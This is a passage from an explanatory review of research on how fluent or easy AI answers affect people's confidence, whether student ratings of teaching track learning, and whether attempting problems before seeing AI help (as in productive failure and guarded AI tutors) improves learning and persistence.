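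Difficulty therefore seems to help only when it makes people do something useful. Mixing painters' works may help students by making them compare styles, which the test requires. A blurry font makes them work out the letters, but they learn nothing more about lightning by doing so.

### Confidence in AI answers

AI answers raise the same problem, although AI writing isn't always easy to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) cites research that found a dense, noun-heavy style in language models' text, but notes that few academics have studied whether people find such text harder to follow. An answer can be grammatical and sound expert but still take work to understand, so researchers need to measure how easy it feels.

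Length is easier to measure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one set of experiments, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the explanation's length. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

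People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right answer about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Guessing would give 50%.

People also trusted an answer less when the AI wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, which predicted fairly well whether the model was right. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a designer can make an answer's wording informative by tying it to something that predicts accuracy. But people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

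These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, on questions where the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They are also poor evidence about ease, because a long explanation takes more work to read than a short one. People may have taken the length as a sign of expertise.

### When the AI is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how people use unreliable AI advice. A total of 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model would almost always get wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

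Only one of the experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

| | No payment, no AI | No payment, AI | Payment, no AI | Payment, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |

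The abstract describes confidence as nearly doubling, which fits the paid groups. In the unpaid groups, confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI as without it.

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, it was more than 50 percentage points too high. This overconfidence also cost them money. By these averages, a paid participant lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 8 cents without it. Participants with AI could have avoided any loss by declining every time.

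However, the experiments don't show that fluency caused this. They compared people who had an AI answer with people who had none, so they can't separate the effect of smooth wording from the effect of having an answer at all. Long, polished explanations can't be the reason, because the researchers told the model to answer briefly in the first experiment and reused its answers in the later ones. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: fluency, trust in the AI, and that people see less downside in committing to an answer when they have one ready. The results also don't show how people would behave with an AI that is usually right, because this one almost never was.

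*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs that required more effort from users. People using the ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a proportional rise in frustration. This is good evidence that a feeling of understanding can mislead, but the designs differed both in what users had to do and in how easy they felt to use, so the study can't isolate the effect of ease.

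### Recent attempts to separate ease from correctness

Zhang and colleagues varied whether a text was true while keeping the writing fluent. Without any sign of what supported the claims, their 81 participants gave fabricated text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a display showed the supporting evidence, participants rated true text more than 4 points higher than fabricated text. But the researchers had set the display to be correct every time. When they tested the automatic version on 200 AI answers, its scores separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Because no one read a badly written version, the experiment can't show how much the fluent writing affected the ratings.

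In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied readability in a translation tool tested with 306 people. One version of each translation was easier to read, and the other kept more of the original content. When the original text appeared beside the translation, participants rated the more faithful version higher if the original was simple, and rated the two about equally if it was complex. So they did not simply prefer the version that was easier to read, but because that version was also less faithful, a preference for accuracy could have canceled out a preference for ease.

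Two other experiments suggest that smoother or more forceful answers aren't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge claims before and after reading AI answers that varied in detail and expressed confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed beliefs, but were less likely to make people switch sides. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), among people using the same version of a chatbot, changes in confidence did not clearly correlate with the length or readability of its answers. However, the researchers did not deliberately vary readability, and the correlations could have missed a small effect.

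A better experiment would use four versions of each AI answer, combining right or wrong content with easy or difficult wording. The versions would have the same length, level of detail and expressed confidence, and researchers would check reading times and ask readers how easy the text felt. A fifth group would see the bare answer, to show how much of the effect comes from having an answer at all.

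If easier wording made people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, they would be mistaking ease for a sign of truth. If it made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it would be helping them understand the answers well enough to judge them. Ratings would help in choosing between aids only if people also rated right answers higher than equally easy wrong ones.

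Misplaced trust in easy answers, like other overreliance, could still raise total accuracy if the AI is usually right. An experiment could measure how much people trust an answer because it seems easy, but designers would also need to know how often their own AI is right.

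## Whether students' ratings of teaching track what they learn

Universities began collecting *student evaluations of teaching*, in which students rate a course or teacher, as early as the 1920s, and nearly every college in North America now uses them. Murray, Boothby and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the personal and professional factors associated with student evaluations*, write that these ratings have dominated the evaluation of teaching at US universities, despite accusations of bias. If people's satisfaction with something that takes effort can stand in for measured results, decades of these ratings should track exam scores.

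### Comparing sections of the same course

Researchers can't compare teachers using scores from different courses, because the exams differ, so they use a *multisection design*. A university splits a large course into sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same syllabus and final exam. Students rate their teacher before the exam. The researchers average the ratings and the scores within each section, then correlate the two averages across sections. They use averages because keen students may give high ratings and score well whoever teaches them.

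*Student Ratings of Instruction and Their Relationship to Student Learning* (Centra, 1976) compared ratings with learning across 72 sections of seven courses. Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined results from 68 courses. The average correlation with exam scores was 0.43 for overall ratings of the teacher and 0.47 for overall ratings of the course. At a correlation of 0.43, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher-scoring section about 64% of the time. Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how much they learned from each.

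Many researchers considered the question settled. In a sample of publications that Greenwald (1997) classified, the number critical of student ratings fell from 15 in 1976–1980 to 3 in 1981–1985.

### How small studies and prior ability changed the estimate

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, re-examined Cohen's data and found that he had given every study equal weight. More than a third of the studies had ten or fewer sections, and some had only five.

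With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with 30 sections 0.36 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to be those in which chance inflated the correlation. The published results fit this explanation. One macroeconomics course with five sections had a correlation of 0.92, and a microeconomics course with 190 sections had one of 0.04. Centra's seven courses, with between 7 and 22 sections each, ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

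Uttl and colleagues also collected newer studies, for a total of 97, and separately analyzed the 34 that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability. This adjustment matters because students usually choose their sections. If strong students sign up for popular teachers, those teachers' sections will score well even if the teaching adds nothing. The table gives the correlation between overall teacher ratings and exam scores. Small studies are treated more strictly further down the table.

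| | Cohen's studies | All 97 studies | 34 studies adjusted for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every study counts equally | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Larger studies count more | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Only studies with 30 or more sections | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Only the largest tenth of studies | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Trend extended to a study of unlimited size | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Small studies explain only part of the drop. Correcting for them lowers Cohen's figure from 0.43 to 0.27, which is still clearly positive. The rest of the drop comes from adding other studies, several of them large, and from adjusting for ability.

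Uttl and colleagues conclude that the correlation is zero, but their data are also consistent with a small positive one. Simply giving larger studies more weight yields an ability-adjusted estimate of 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.32. The lower estimates depend heavily on a few studies. The largest tenth of the ability-adjusted studies appears to be four studies, three of them from a 2007 paper by Weinberg and Hashimoto. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, note that teachers wrote their own tests in a 2009 study by Weinberg, Hashimoto and a colleague. If the 2007 paper covered the same courses, it doesn't meet Uttl and colleagues' requirement that all sections share one measure of learning.

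Even so, a university can't rely on the correlation being close to Cohen's figure. At a correlation of 0.1, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher-scoring section about 53% of the time.

### Following students into later courses

A final exam measures what students know at the end of a course, but some may have forgotten it by the next one. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used US Air Force Academy records to follow students into later courses. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses, so they can't choose their professors. All students, including those who do badly in introductory calculus, must then take more mathematics, physics and engineering. On the calculus exams, one professor graded every student's answer to a given question, so an easy grader could not raise only her own students' scores.

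Having a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Professors' effects on scores in later courses were about as large, but different professors did well on the two measures. The next table shows how professors' estimated effects related to their ratings and experience, in standard deviations of those effects.

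| | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Rated one point higher for clear, well-organized teaching | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Rated one point higher for how much students learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| More than three years' teaching experience | −0.79 | +0.66 |

This pattern held for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, although three of the six negative results were only marginally significant. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in ratings.

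The losses were tiny for any one student. When a professor's rating for helping students learn was one point higher, that professor's students scored at most about 0.02 standard deviations lower in later courses.

The reversal may also be weaker than it looks. Carrell and West ranked professors by each of their two estimated effects, and the ranks had a correlation of −0.68. But their published variances imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between the underlying effects, which is not statistically significant. Their model uses both sets of scores to calculate each of a professor's estimates, which can make the estimates more negatively correlated than the effects are. This may also exaggerate the negative link with ratings. In a 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West made a milder claim about the full range of subjects, calling ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement.

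The same variances show why ratings can look worse than they are in a multisection study. A section's average score depends on its professor, on events that affect the whole class and on which students happen to be in it. With 20 students to a section, ratings that measured each professor's effect perfectly would have a correlation with average calculus scores of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0028}{0.0028+0.0255+0.7012/20}}\approx 0.21$$

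where the three variances are those for professors, class-wide events and individual students. Against that ceiling, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that ratings and professors' real effects on the exam had a correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough calculation, because the estimate of how much professors differ is very uncertain and teachers may differ more elsewhere. It does mean that a correlation near 0.1 is weak evidence that students can't recognize teaching that helps them on the exam.

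The second study to combine random assignment with required later courses was *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014). It followed students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998 and were randomly assigned to classes in each compulsory course. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings, while those whose students got high grades in the current course got better ones.

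The differences between teachers were larger at Bocconi, but their size is less certain. In a July 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated that students of the best teachers earned later grades 23% of a standard deviation higher than students of the worst, a gap worth about 14 euros a month in starting pay. In another draft from that year, they had estimated the gap at 43%. All students in a degree program took the same exam, but teachers usually graded their own classes, and a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. Lenient grading could therefore explain some of the link between current grades and ratings at Bocconi, but not at the academy.

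### Why well-rated teachers' students might do worse later

Kornell and Hausman reviewed both studies and argued that the two research designs measure different things (Kornell also ran the experiments on painters' styles). Teachers who prepare students closely for the exam may get good scores and good ratings. Those who cover more and make students struggle may get neither, though their students remember more. Kornell and Hausman suspected that the second group creates desirable difficulties, for example by mixing types of problem, giving frequent quizzes or setting cumulative exams. They said that this was speculation and that their list of practices came from intuition. Neither study recorded what teachers did in class.

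Other explanations fit the same data. The academy's professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it. In an ordinary course, a teacher who covers more material can also test it, so her students might do well and rate her highly. In the 2009 study in which teachers wrote their own tests, ratings did not predict later performance after the researchers accounted for first-course grades. That is a weaker result than a negative relationship, although students in that study chose their own courses. Carrell and West also suggest that students with a disappointing calculus grade may work harder afterward to make up for it, in which case their later scores would partly reflect their own effort.

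In Braga and colleagues' model, good teachers demand more work, weaker students find that work more unpleasant, and students' ratings reflect both what they gained and how unpleasant the work was. A low rating can then be an accurate report of effort, as people who want ratings to count in their own right would argue. If the model is right, ratings should agree better with later results in classes with more high-ability students, and they did. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though the questionnaire asked about the whole course, which shows that mood affects ratings but not that effort does.

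Demanding teaching doesn't always lower ratings. Kornell and Hausman describe an introductory biology course whose teachers added daily quizzes and group problem-solving. Final exam scores rose, and students rated the instructor higher even though they found the course more challenging. The comparison was between semesters, so other changes may have contributed, but the result resembles that of the medical-school trial, in which students favored the more active session.

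### Lenient grading and bias against women

Students tend to give better ratings when they expect better grades. This alone doesn't show that easy grading raises ratings, because a good teacher's students should earn higher grades. Studies that hold learning constant provide better evidence. Braga and colleagues cite one by Krautmann and Sander (1999), who found that among teachers whose students had learned equally well, those who gave higher grades got better ratings. The reliability of this comparison depends on how well learning was measured. *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*, a paper on medical schools, cites a 2020 study by Looi and colleagues that linked easier assessment to more favorable ratings.

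Lenient grading can't be the whole explanation, because ratings still rose with calculus scores at the academy, where professors shared the grading. Things unrelated to teaching or grades can also affect ratings. In one experiment that Kornell and Hausman cite, ratings went up when teachers handed out chocolate.

Researchers disagree more about bias against women. Kornell and Hausman describe a randomized experiment with online courses, in which MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt told some students that their instructor was a man and others that it was a woman. Students gave higher ratings to instructors they thought were men, whatever the instructors' actual gender. But Aleamoni (1999) listed the effect of an instructor's gender among the myths about ratings. Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the student's gender and on whether the teacher behaves as students expect a man or a woman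 to behave. Kornell and Hausman attribute some of the conflict to poorly controlled studies and differences between questionnaires, but they also think the effect may really vary between settings. The online experiment is the more direct evidence that bias can occur, since it changed only what students believed about the instructor, but it can't show how common or how large the bias is elsewhere.

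Bias in students' ratings is a separate problem from a weak link between ratings and learning. If students took 0.3 points off every woman's rating, the ratings could still rank women correctly against other women, and men against other men, but a university that ranked everyone together would promote some of the wrong people.

### The case for keeping ratings

Defenders of ratings argue that exam scores leave out much of what students are entitled to expect. Students attend the classes, so they can report whether explanations were clear, the course was organized and the teacher treated them with respect. Marsh, a prominent defender, wrote that ratings describe the process of teaching as well as its product. A student's report that a teacher belittled her would matter even if she got full marks.

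This is a good argument for asking students specific questions, but a weaker one for using a single overall score. Even from specific answers, you can't tell how much students will retain, since students of the academy's professors rated highest for clarity and organization did slightly worse later.

Ratings can also help teachers improve. Cohen's *Effectiveness of Student-Rating Feedback for Improving College Instruction* combined 22 comparisons and found that teachers who saw their ratings midway through a semester were rated 0.16 points higher at the end than those who didn't. But the outcome was another rating, so it isn't clear whether their students learned more.

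Kornell and Hausman would keep ratings because they give teachers a reason to prepare and to respond to students. They compare ratings to the grades given by a teacher who marks papers badly. The grades are unfair, but without them many students would put less work into their papers. By this reasoning, ratings could improve teaching overall even if they ranked teachers in slightly the wrong order. Nobody has tested this by randomly choosing which teachers students rate.

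Kornell and Hausman want universities to add observation by expert teachers and, where possible, measures of how students do after the course. *It's time to change the way we evaluate teaching*, from the University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence, also calls for change, citing the meta-analysis by Uttl and colleagues. That analysis is a good reason to stop using ratings to measure learning, but it doesn't address their use as feedback, which Uttl and colleagues call uncontroversial.

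### How far the comparison with decision aids holds

Universities rely on student ratings partly because it is hard to compare how much students learn from different teachers. Each student usually takes a course once, with one teacher, and rates it once. A company testing a decision aid has much less need to rely on ratings, because it can score the aid on every case with a known answer and have the same person try two versions on hundreds of cases. Decision aids are more like teaching in this respect when their users learn the right answer late or never, as with some medical diagnoses.

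Teachers also know that students will rate them, and can try to raise their ratings by grading generously or cutting difficult material. A decision aid has no motive to seek better ratings, although the company that makes it may.

The most important difference between rating teachers and rating decision aids is what people compare. Teachers differ in personality, experience, accent and much else that can affect a rating, whereas two versions of a screen may differ only in whether the user judges before seeing the advice. A weak correlation between ratings and learning across teachers therefore doesn't show that ratings would fail to identify the better screen. The physics experiment at Harvard is a closer match, because the same instructors taught the same material in two ways.

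The timing of the test matters for aids as well as courses. Anyone who looked only at calculus exams would have thought the academy's highly rated professors were the better teachers. A hospital could avoid the same mistake by randomly assigning trainees to two versions of an aid and comparing their unaided diagnoses a year later.

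## Whether attempting a problem first improves learning

A hospital that asks trainees to judge an X-ray before they see the AI's advice may hope they will diagnose better on their own a year later. Most of the support for that hope comes from research on learning, in which people often remember or understand an answer better if they first try to produce it themselves. But participants in that research usually get a correct answer soon after their attempt, whereas users of decision aids often don't.

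### The generation effect

The *generation effect* is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) demonstrated this with pairs of words. In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards. One group saw complete pairs, such as *rapid–fast*. The other group saw *rapid–f*, knew that the missing word was a synonym, and had to produce *fast*. Everyone said both words aloud once. On a test immediately afterward, students picked out the second word of each pair from sets of three. Those who had generated the words recognized more of them and were more confident when they were right.

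The clues made the answers predictable, so both groups studied the same words. Students who chose their own words might have picked ones that were easier to remember. The effect also appeared when each student did both tasks, and when students didn't know a test was coming.

In a third experiment, which used rhymes such as *save–cave*, students were better at recognizing the words they had generated, but not the words that had prompted them. By analogy, a radiologist who judges first might better remember having called a dog's heart enlarged, but recognizing an enlarged heart in the next dog is a different skill.

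In a 2007 meta-analysis of the generation effect, Bertsch, Pesta, Wiscott and McDaniel found an average effect of 0.40, presumably in standard deviations, across 86 studies, according to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*. The effect was larger after longer delays, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*.

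The first of these two papers reports that simple tasks produced larger effects in that meta-analysis, but the second reports that difficulty made no difference in it. According to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, a later meta-analysis by McCurdy and colleagues (2020) also found that the effect did not depend on difficulty. None of this suggests that designers should make the user's first judgment harder than necessary.

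McCurdy and colleagues also found that the advantage was about twice as large when the same people generated some items and read others (0.144) as when separate groups did each (0.073). This may be because people who do both pay more attention to the items they generate and less to the ones they read. A judge-first screen that asks for a judgment on every case is more like the comparison between separate groups, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. If the software asks for a judgment only on doubtful cases, users might remember those cases better partly because they pay less attention to the others.

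### Wrong guesses followed by the right answer

Slamecka and Graf's students rarely failed to produce the intended word, and the researchers left out the items they missed, whereas someone judging an X-ray may well be wrong.

Guessing an answer before seeing it can help people remember it, even when the guess is wrong. In 2012 Huelser and Metcalfe had people either study a pair of words for 5 or 10 seconds, or see only the first word, guess the second for 5 seconds and then see the correct pair for 5 seconds. Someone shown *bread* might guess *butter* before learning that the answer was *oven*. People remembered the right answer best after guessing wrong if the two words were related, but guessing did not help if they were unrelated. People didn't realize that guessing had helped, even just after a test on which it had. Similarly, the students who learned painters' styles better from mixed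 study didn't think they had.

A random guess therefore probably does little to improve learning. The guesser needs to know enough to come close to the answer, and someone then has to supply it.

### Kapur's lesson on standard deviation

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed *productive failure*, which extends the idea from single words to concepts. Students attempt a problem, usually without success, before a teacher explains the solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) introduces the method with a lesson on standard deviation, a measure of how much numbers vary. Usually, a teacher explains the concept and the formula before students apply them to problems.

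In one version of the problem, students invent a measure of how consistently soccer players score. The table shows a small example with made-up numbers.

| | Goals in five seasons | Average | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 14, 10, 14, 18, 14 | 14 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Player B | 10, 18, 14, 10, 18 | 14 | 8 | 3.6 |

Player A looks steadier, but students have to find a number that shows it. Both players have the same average and the same range, which is the gap between a player's best and worst seasons. Some students might add up how far each season was from the average, but the differences above and below cancel out, so the total is zero for both players.

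The teacher then compares the students' attempts and shows how the standard formula deals with the problem. Squaring the differences makes them all positive, so they no longer cancel:

$$\text{A: }\sqrt{\frac{0+16+0+16+0}{5}}\approx 2.5 \qquad \text{B: }\sqrt{\frac{16+16+0+16+16}{5}}\approx 3.6$$

Students who have just seen their own totals come to zero have a reason to care about the squaring, while those who got the formula first can calculate both answers without wondering why the squaring is there. Kapur proposes that the failed attempt brings to mind what students already know and draws their attention to the features that matter, so they get more from the teacher's explanation.

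### Which students and lessons benefit

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which some students tried a problem before instruction and others had instruction first. Students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). They did no better at carrying out procedures (−0.03, from 51 comparisons). In the soccer example, students who tried first would better understand why the formula works but would be no better at using it.

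The benefit was larger in lessons that followed Kapur's design closely. The researchers scored each lesson on up to seven features. The features that best predicted a benefit were group work, students producing several solutions, and a teacher who built on those solutions and discussed them with the class. An ordinary judge-first screen has none of these. The user works alone and enters one answer, and the AI gives the same advice regardless of that answer.

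Some of that larger benefit may come from less careful comparisons, because researchers mostly tested the versions of productive failure with the most design features less strictly. About half of the comparisons randomly assigned students and changed only the order of the two phases. These included 32% of the design features on average. The other half compared whole classes, which could also differ in their teachers or activities, and included 77% on average.

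Sinha and Kapur also give an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, more than double their uncorrected estimate of 0.36. This is surprising because such corrections usually lower an estimate. Their method uses only the statistically significant results and can overestimate the average effect when the true effect varies between studies, as it probably does here, so 0.36 is the safer estimate.

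Students in grades 2 to 5 did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, when instruction came before they tried the problem. This difference is too small to show that trying first harms young children, but they clearly benefited less from it than older students did. Young children may have many ideas about a problem but few relevant ones.

Giving instruction first also worked better for teaching general skills, such as designing a fair experiment. Suppose a child testing what makes a toy car go faster raises the ramp and changes the wheels at the same time. The car speeds up, so she feels she has succeeded, although she can't tell which change mattered. Because nothing shows her that her attempt failed, she doesn't notice a gap in her knowledge when the teacher explains. Users of a decision aid are in a similar position when nobody tells them whether their first judgment was right.

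### The objection from cognitive load theory

*Cognitive load theory* starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner with no method for solving a problem may use up that capacity on trial and error and have little left for learning. Supporters of the theory therefore recommend explaining the concept and showing worked examples before setting problems.

The paper *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* applies this reasoning to the generation effect and similar findings. *Element interactivity* is how many parts of the material a learner has to consider together. A student can learn that *rapid* goes with *fast* without thinking about any other pair, but can't understand standard deviation without relating the average, the differences from it and their squares. On this view, extra difficulty may help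 students learn word pairs but make it harder for them to learn standard deviation.

Defenders of productive failure reply that their students still get the full explanation later, and that a failed attempt is worth the time if it prepares them for that explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons in the meta-analysis involved mathematics or physics, where the parts of a problem usually depend on each other, and trying first still helped on average. This is good evidence against always explaining first, but trying first may still have limits. Sinha and Kapur acknowledge newer work suggesting that its advantage may shrink as material gets more complex.

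Students may not need to attempt the problem themselves. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) compared students who attempted a problem with students who observed someone else's failed attempt. Those who watched the whole attempt learned at least as much from the lesson that followed as those who tried the problem. Among these observers, students who already knew more gained more, while prior knowledge made no difference among those who tried the problem. If that result holds up, some of the benefit comes from seeing why plausible answers fail, which a decision aid could show without asking the user for a judgment.

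### Trying a problem before seeing an AI's explanation

The closest test of whether attempting a problem first helps people learn from AI is *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Participants practiced high school math problems with different kinds of help, then answered similar questions without any. In the first experiment, with 1,200 participants, people learned more from a language model's explanations than from seeing only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for those who tried the problems before reading the explanations.

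A second experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. A flawed explanation can still contain a useful method. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, participants improved because they adopted the strategies in the explanations.

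The lessons were very short. In the first experiment, participants worked on two practice problems and two test problems about a minute apart, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*. The problems were multiple-choice questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The experiment supports trying a problem first to get more from an explanation, but it doesn't show whether this helps people keep a skill for a year.

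In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study an economics text for a paid test. Some had only the text, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read for 10 minutes before they could use the tutor. Compared with students who had no tutor, those with open access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best.

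The difference of 0.21 between the two tutor groups is only suggestive evidence, although it is described as significant in the abstract. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. Students who had to wait had 10 fewer minutes with the tutor. They sent a burst of long prompts as soon as it appeared, while those with open access sent prompts more gradually.

The reading-first group had to wait before asking for help, but nobody in it had to commit to a solution. Their treatment was therefore more like the 30-second wait in the 2021 meal experiment than a judge-first screen. The result still suggests that forcing people to start alone can interrupt a sensible way of working, especially when they would have read the text anyway.

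### An open chatbot and a guarded tutor

When people can either try a problem or ask for the answer, many ask. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied the consequences in a Turkish high school in 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in its final version in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 attended four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice differed between groups. One group had their textbook and notes. The second also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a guarded tutor, also based on GPT-4, that was told to give hints, not answers. Teachers had given it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table gives average scores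 out of 100, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same.

Students overestimated both chatbots, even the guarded tutor, which made them do more of the work. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not.

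The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, it was right only 51% of the time. But students' scores did not clearly drop more on exam problems similar to those the chatbot tended to get wrong. The researchers conclude that the main problem was that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm.

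Unlike the open chatbot, the guarded tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and advice. The experiment can't show how much each difference helped. The tutor also didn't require students to attempt a problem before the first hint, so the experiment is more direct evidence for giving hints instead of answers than for having people make their own judgment first.

In another experiment, *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found that students who asked a language model for more explanations understood topics better, while those who asked it for solutions understood them less well. Asking for more explanations did not improve overall results, possibly because students covered fewer topics. These are correlations, because students chose how to use the model.

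### Persistence after AI help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked at whether people also give up sooner after using AI. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants solved a series of fraction problems or reading questions, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot the correct solutions. After the series, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

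| Last three problems | People analyzed | Solved: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group with AI probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant.

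The evidence on persistence is less consistent. In the second experiment, which had the largest sample and the better design, the overall difference in skipping was not significant. Participants' pay also didn't depend on right answers, so the experiments measure how long people keep trying when little is at stake.

Liu and colleagues then divided the second experiment's AI group by how people said they had used the chatbot.

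| | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worse and skipped more problems than those who asked for hints. Their solve rate was also 11 points lower than on their pretest, while people without AI solved about as many as before. People who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

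But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues say that the participants' choices may not have caused these differences. People who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than people without AI, although both groups had practiced unaided. The AI can't have caused that gap, so the pretest, with only three easy problems, probably missed some difference in skill or motivation. A similar difference could partly explain the low scores of those who asked for answers. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives only hints or one that gives only answers would show whether the type of help affects scores.

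Liu and colleagues suggest that after an AI has finished tasks in seconds, people expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. If so, users' ratings of a screen that asks them to judge first would depend partly on what they had used before, and people accustomed to instant answers would dislike it most. None of the three experiments tested this, and all measured performance immediately after a session of about 15 minutes.

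### Differences between lessons and decision aids

The lessons in this research nearly always include the correct answer, whereas a decision aid gives advice that may be wrong, and its user may not learn the correct answer for months, if ever. A radiologist who calls a finding absent, then changes her answer after seeing the AI's red triangle, doesn't know whether the change was correct.

A clinician who treats an AI's advice as the correct answer can learn something false from many of their disagreements, even if the AI is much more accurate than she is. In an invented example, she is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and she is right in 8 of those 26, so nearly a third of her apparent corrections are wrong. An aid used for training could avoid this by including old cases with confirmed diagnoses.

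Productive failure also teaches students concepts they don't have yet, and it hasn't improved their skill at procedures. An experienced radiologist already knows what an enlarged heart looks like. Judging first might keep her in practice, but research on teaching new concepts is poor evidence for that.

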